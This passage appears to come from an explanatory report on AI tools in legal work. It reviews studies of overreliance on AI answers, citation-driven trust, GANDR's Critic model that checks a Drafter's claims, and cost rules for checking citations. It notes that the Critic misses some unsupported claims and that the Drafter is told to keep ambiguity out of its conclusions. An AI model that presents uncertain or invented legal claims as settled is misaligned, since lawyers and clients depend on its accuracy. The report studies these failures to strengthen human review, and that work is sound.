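| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People with no help beyond the answer agreed more often when Theta was wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, while explanations made them agree more with both. The best choice depends on how accurate the tool is. When Theta was right half the time, people gave correct answers 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and explanations together. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 69.2% and 74.2%.

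Three of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the Brazil question, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Because there were only three such explanations and nobody had planted the contradictions, other features of those questions may account for part of the gap.

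The main weakness of source links is that people rarely open them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though more careful people may simply have clicked more. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but people who opened them still got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong.

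A citation can also raise trust without supporting the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random links taken from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the cited answers, and a check meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address.

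Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans and found that invalid links raised trust just as much as valid ones. The two studies' results may differ because readers can see at a glance that a link's address is about an unrelated subject, but they have to open a broken link to discover that it doesn't work.

Outside experiments, users often have no source to open. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% of the responses with a checkable claim invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links, so the true gap may be smaller.

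Even a working link to a real legal source can mislead. De Martim (*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, 2026) argues that legal tools with a search function now invent fewer sources but cite real ones that are out of date or out of context. For example, one item in Brazil's constitution lists "religious entities and temples of any cult", but the prohibition that protects them is in the opening words of the article. A tool that retrieved only the item would cite real law but miss the prohibition. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. A tool could reduce the risk by showing the surrounding text and the dates when the cited version was in force.

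#### Putting contradictions side by side

Contradictions are harder to spot in long documents than in Theta's short answers. *CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds conflicting clauses in a contract and displays them together. The tool first maps which paragraphs refer to each other or cover similar subjects, then gives a language model each paragraph along with the paragraphs related to it.

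The researchers planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. The tool found 15 of the 20, while the same model without the map found 8. In the two longest contracts, the tool found 7 and the model alone found 2. The tool also raised 13 other alerts, compared with 6 for the model alone. The researchers accept the extra alerts because each takes limited time to review, whereas a missed contradiction is a hidden legal risk. Three contract lawyers liked the tool but differed on whether they would use it, and the study didn't measure whether it helped them catch more errors.

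### Claim-level support

Claim-level support spares the user some of the searching. It links each statement in an output to a source passage, with a judgement on whether the passage bears it out. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, describe a system that produces these judgements along with a legal answer:

1. A search supplies eight passages that may help answer the question.
2. A language model called the Drafter writes a conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, an application to the facts, and the conclusion again. It must end every claim in the explanation and application with the label of a retrieved passage.
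3. A simple program checks that the draft has this structure.
4. A second copy of the model, the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into single claims and marks each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong source.
5. If the structure is sound, the system releases the draft with the Critic's list. If not, the Drafter tries again, and after three failed rounds the system marks the answer as failed.

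The Critic therefore can't stop a well-structured draft, even if it marks every claim as unsupported. Someone has to read the list.

Qian and colleagues tested GANDR on 185 items from existing legal benchmarks. An answer counted as correct only if another model judged its conclusion right and every citation matched a retrieved passage. GANDR scored 70.8%. The best of five alternatives, a single model that used the same structure and checked its own work, scored 59.5%. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the lead shrank to 3.2 points.

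The claim checks did not produce this lead. The system released the first draft in 912 of 925 runs, and no rewrite turned a failed draft into a passing one. Qian and colleagues credit the lead to the Drafter's instructions and the release rule, and accept that part of it may come from leaving out the rival's self-check instructions. The result is good evidence for making a model cite in a fixed format, but it doesn't show that the Critic's judgments are correct.

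#### When the checking model is wrong

A separate test covers the Critic. Two legally trained collaborators labelled 148 claims without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with each other on 131. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Needed attention, according to both people | Fully supported, according to both people |
|---|---|---|
| Critic flagged the claim | 77 | 19 |
| Critic marked it as supported | 11 | 24 |

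80% of the Critic's flags were justified, and it flagged 88% of the claims that needed attention. But 11 of the 35 claims it marked as supported (31%) were not fully supported. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 48%.

The 88% figure is probably too high for ordinary drafts. The researchers chose equal numbers of claims with each of the four verdicts, so the Critic had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. Suppose it flags 4 claims in a 20-claim memorandum and passes the other 16. At the same rates, about 3 of the flags would be justified and about 5 of the passed claims would need attention, so the Critic would catch only about 3 of the 8 problems. Some of the 5 missed problems might be minor, because "partly supported" counts as a problem.

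The Critic was also poor at naming the problem. Its exact verdict matched the human one for only 45.8% of claims, so a user should treat any flag as a reason to open the source and pay little attention to the label. A false flag wastes a few minutes, but a false "supported" verdict is worse because it may persuade the user to skip the source. The test also couldn't detect claims that the Critic dropped when it split up the draft.

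Claims that something does not exist are especially hard to check against a citation. In one example, a draft said that a marketing agreement did not cover ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The Critic marked the claim as unsupported, but the system released the draft anyway. The draft may have been right, but no single clause can prove that a contract leaves something out. Legal memoranda depend on claims of the same kind, such as "No later decision has changed this rule."

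GANDR's instructions also forbid the Drafter to hedge in either conclusion. If the law is ambiguous, the Drafter must say so in the application section, where a partner who reads only the conclusion won't see it.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

People tend to adjust an answer they have already seen rather than start afresh. One remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judge whether the defendants were likely to be guilty. A supposed AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

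| Share of people who were right | Judged before seeing the AI's view | Saw the AI's view first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Decision with the wrong AI view on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% (not significantly different) |

The large advantage in the top row was measured before those who judged first had seen the AI's mistake. Once they saw it, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and their remaining advantage could have been due to chance. The middle row shows what people lose by judging without the AI when it is right, though they might have recovered some of that loss after seeing its answer.

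Other studies are more favourable to having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on food choices, in which people who answered first followed wrong AI advice less often and were more accurate. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in earlier research such methods reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. These studies did not test lawyers reviewing long drafts.

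A lighter method is to ask users a question about the AI's approach before they review its draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group first identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

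Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most without adding to the workload, but the support for this is thin. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than the "what if" group, but the difference from the group with no questions wasn't significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower in the assumptions group than in the group with no questions, which is evidence against the conclusion. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful even though that group accepted the most flawed drafts, so a firm shouldn't choose a method by asking users which they like.

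The main drawback is the effort required. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. If the associate has to research the late claim for three hours before she may open the draft, the tool saves her little time. She could instead take five minutes to write down the time limit, when it starts and the leading cases she remembers, then compare her notes with the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this shorter version on lawyers.

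### Declining to answer or asking a senior reviewer

A tool can also withhold an answer it is likely to get wrong, but it is hard to decide when it should. GANDR marked only 13 of 925 runs as failed, because of their structure and not because the law was doubtful. When Qian and colleagues instead required the Critic to verify 95% of the claims, the system marked 92.7% of runs as failed, and lawyers would soon abandon a tool that failed that often. Accuracy also fell to 48.1%, because repeated rewriting made the drafts worse.

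Sending doubtful outputs to a senior reviewer keeps the tool useful only if the reviewer knows what to check. In *Jordan v. CHA*, several partners reviewed the brief, but nobody checked the invented case. The tool should therefore send the reviewer the doubtful sentence, its source and the reason for the doubt along with the draft.

#### When is a check worth its cost?

A firm can decide what to check by comparing the cost of a check with the loss it might prevent. It should check when:

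probability of error × loss if the error gets through > cost of checking

Suppose a half-hour check costs $150, and an error in an important citation costs an average of $40,000 in fines, compensation and lost fees. The check is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 150 ÷ 40,000 = 0.375%. A citation with a well-calibrated score of 98% has a 2% chance of being wrong, so it still needs checking, because the expected loss is 0.02 × 40,000 = $800. Only a score above 99.625% would justify skipping the check.

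The rule fails when the score is overconfident. Suppose the tool gives each of 1,000 citations a score of 99.8%. The expected loss seems to be $80 per citation, so the firm skips the checks and saves $150,000. If only 97% of the citations are right, the actual expected loss is $1,200 per citation, or $1.2 million in total.

The firm would also struggle to prove that a score is good enough. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.375% of such citations are wrong, it would have to check about 800 of them, at a cost of $120,000, and find no errors. So for important citations, a score is more useful for deciding what to check first than what to skip. A score can save more time on minor points. If an error would cost only $1,000, the break-even probability rises to 15%, and the firm could reasonably skip a citation scored at 98%.

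The simple rule assumes that a check catches every error. If the associate catches 60% of errors, her check is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds $150 ÷ (0.6 × $40,000) = 0.625%. Suppose a partner's check costs $300 and catches 90%. Using the partner instead of the associate costs another $150 and catches another 30% of errors, so it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds $150 ÷ (0.3 × $40,000) = 1.25%.

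The rule also applies to omissions. At the same hourly rate as the associate's check, three hours of independent research cost $900. If one memorandum in ten lacks a controlling decision and the loss is again $40,000, the research is worth up to $4,000. On these figures, the firm should repeat the research even though this uses up most of the time the tool saved.

The calculation helps a firm allocate its time, but it is no defence to a missed professional duty. A lawyer who is required to verify her citations must do so even when the expected loss is only $80.

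### Recording the signal and the response

A firm needs to know how its signals perform before it can rely on this rule. Its log should therefore record what the tool displayed and what the reviewer did next:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | The sentence about the ruling in *Carver* |
| Signal displayed | Red shading, "60% confident" |
| Threshold | Flag anything below 80% |
| Version | Version 3 of the scoring method |
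| Response | Associate opened the full opinion and corrected the ruling |
| Later finding | Partner confirmed the correction |

The threshold matters because a sentence scored at 75% would be flagged under this setting but not if the vendor lowered the threshold to 70%. The firm should also log the scores of unflagged sentences, since a reviewer may feel reassured when there is no warning.

After a few months, the firm can compare the signals with the corrections, but the comparison is misleading if reviewers check only what the tool flags. Suppose the tool flags 100 of 1,000 citations, and reviewers check those and find 30 errors. Every error in the log was flagged, so the signal appears to catch every error. The firm then checks a random 90 of the 900 unflagged citations and finds 3 errors, which suggests that there are about 30 among all 900 and that the signal caught only about half the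 errors.

#### Could an ignored warning count against a lawyer?

Under settled law in American courts, a lawyer is responsible for what she signs. Neither a high confidence score nor the lack of a software warning would excuse citing an invented case.

We can only infer how courts would treat a logged warning. The lawyers in *Mata*, *Withers* and *Flycatcher* got into trouble because they didn't check, not because they dismissed a confidence signal. But in *Withers*, ignoring the firm's own safeguard counted towards bad faith, and a judge could reason the same way about a lawyer who saw "60% confident" beside a ruling and cited it in a filing without reading it. In a negligence claim, the client could use the logged warning to argue that a careful lawyer would have read the case.

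The lawyer's best defense might be that the tool warned her all the time. If the log shows that most of its flags were false alarms, she had some reason to discount them, and attention would shift to whoever set the threshold. When a firm flags nearly everything to protect itself, its lawyers learn to ignore the flags, and the log records that they did. The firm would do better to flag fewer claims, give a reason for each flag, and let reviewers briefly record why they dismissed one.

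### Which errors would each method catch?

The memorandum contains an invented case, *Brook*, a false account of *Carver*, and no mention of the controlling decision, *Dunn*.

| Method | *Brook* | *Carver* | *Dunn* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and visible contradictions | Yes, if she tries the link and finds no opinion | Yes, if she reads the full opinion, or if the draft contradicts itself | No, unless a source she opens mentions it |
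| Claim-level support | Yes, since no retrieved passage matches the citation | Only if the retrieved text shows the error | No |
| Answering first | Not by itself | Only if she already knows the case | Perhaps, if she remembers it or researches the question herself |
| Declining or asking a senior reviewer | Yes, if the tool flags it and the reviewer looks it up | Yes, if the reviewer reads the opinion | Perhaps, if the reviewer knows the area |

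*Carver* shows why the checking model needs better material than the drafting model had. If both read the same misleading summary, the checking model will mark the false ruling as supported, and the associate will have less reason to open the case than with no check. The tool should fetch the full opinion before it checks the claim.

For *Dunn*, the tool could show the associate the discarded search results beside the draft instead of leaving them in the log. She would still have to recognize the case's importance from its title or a short extract.
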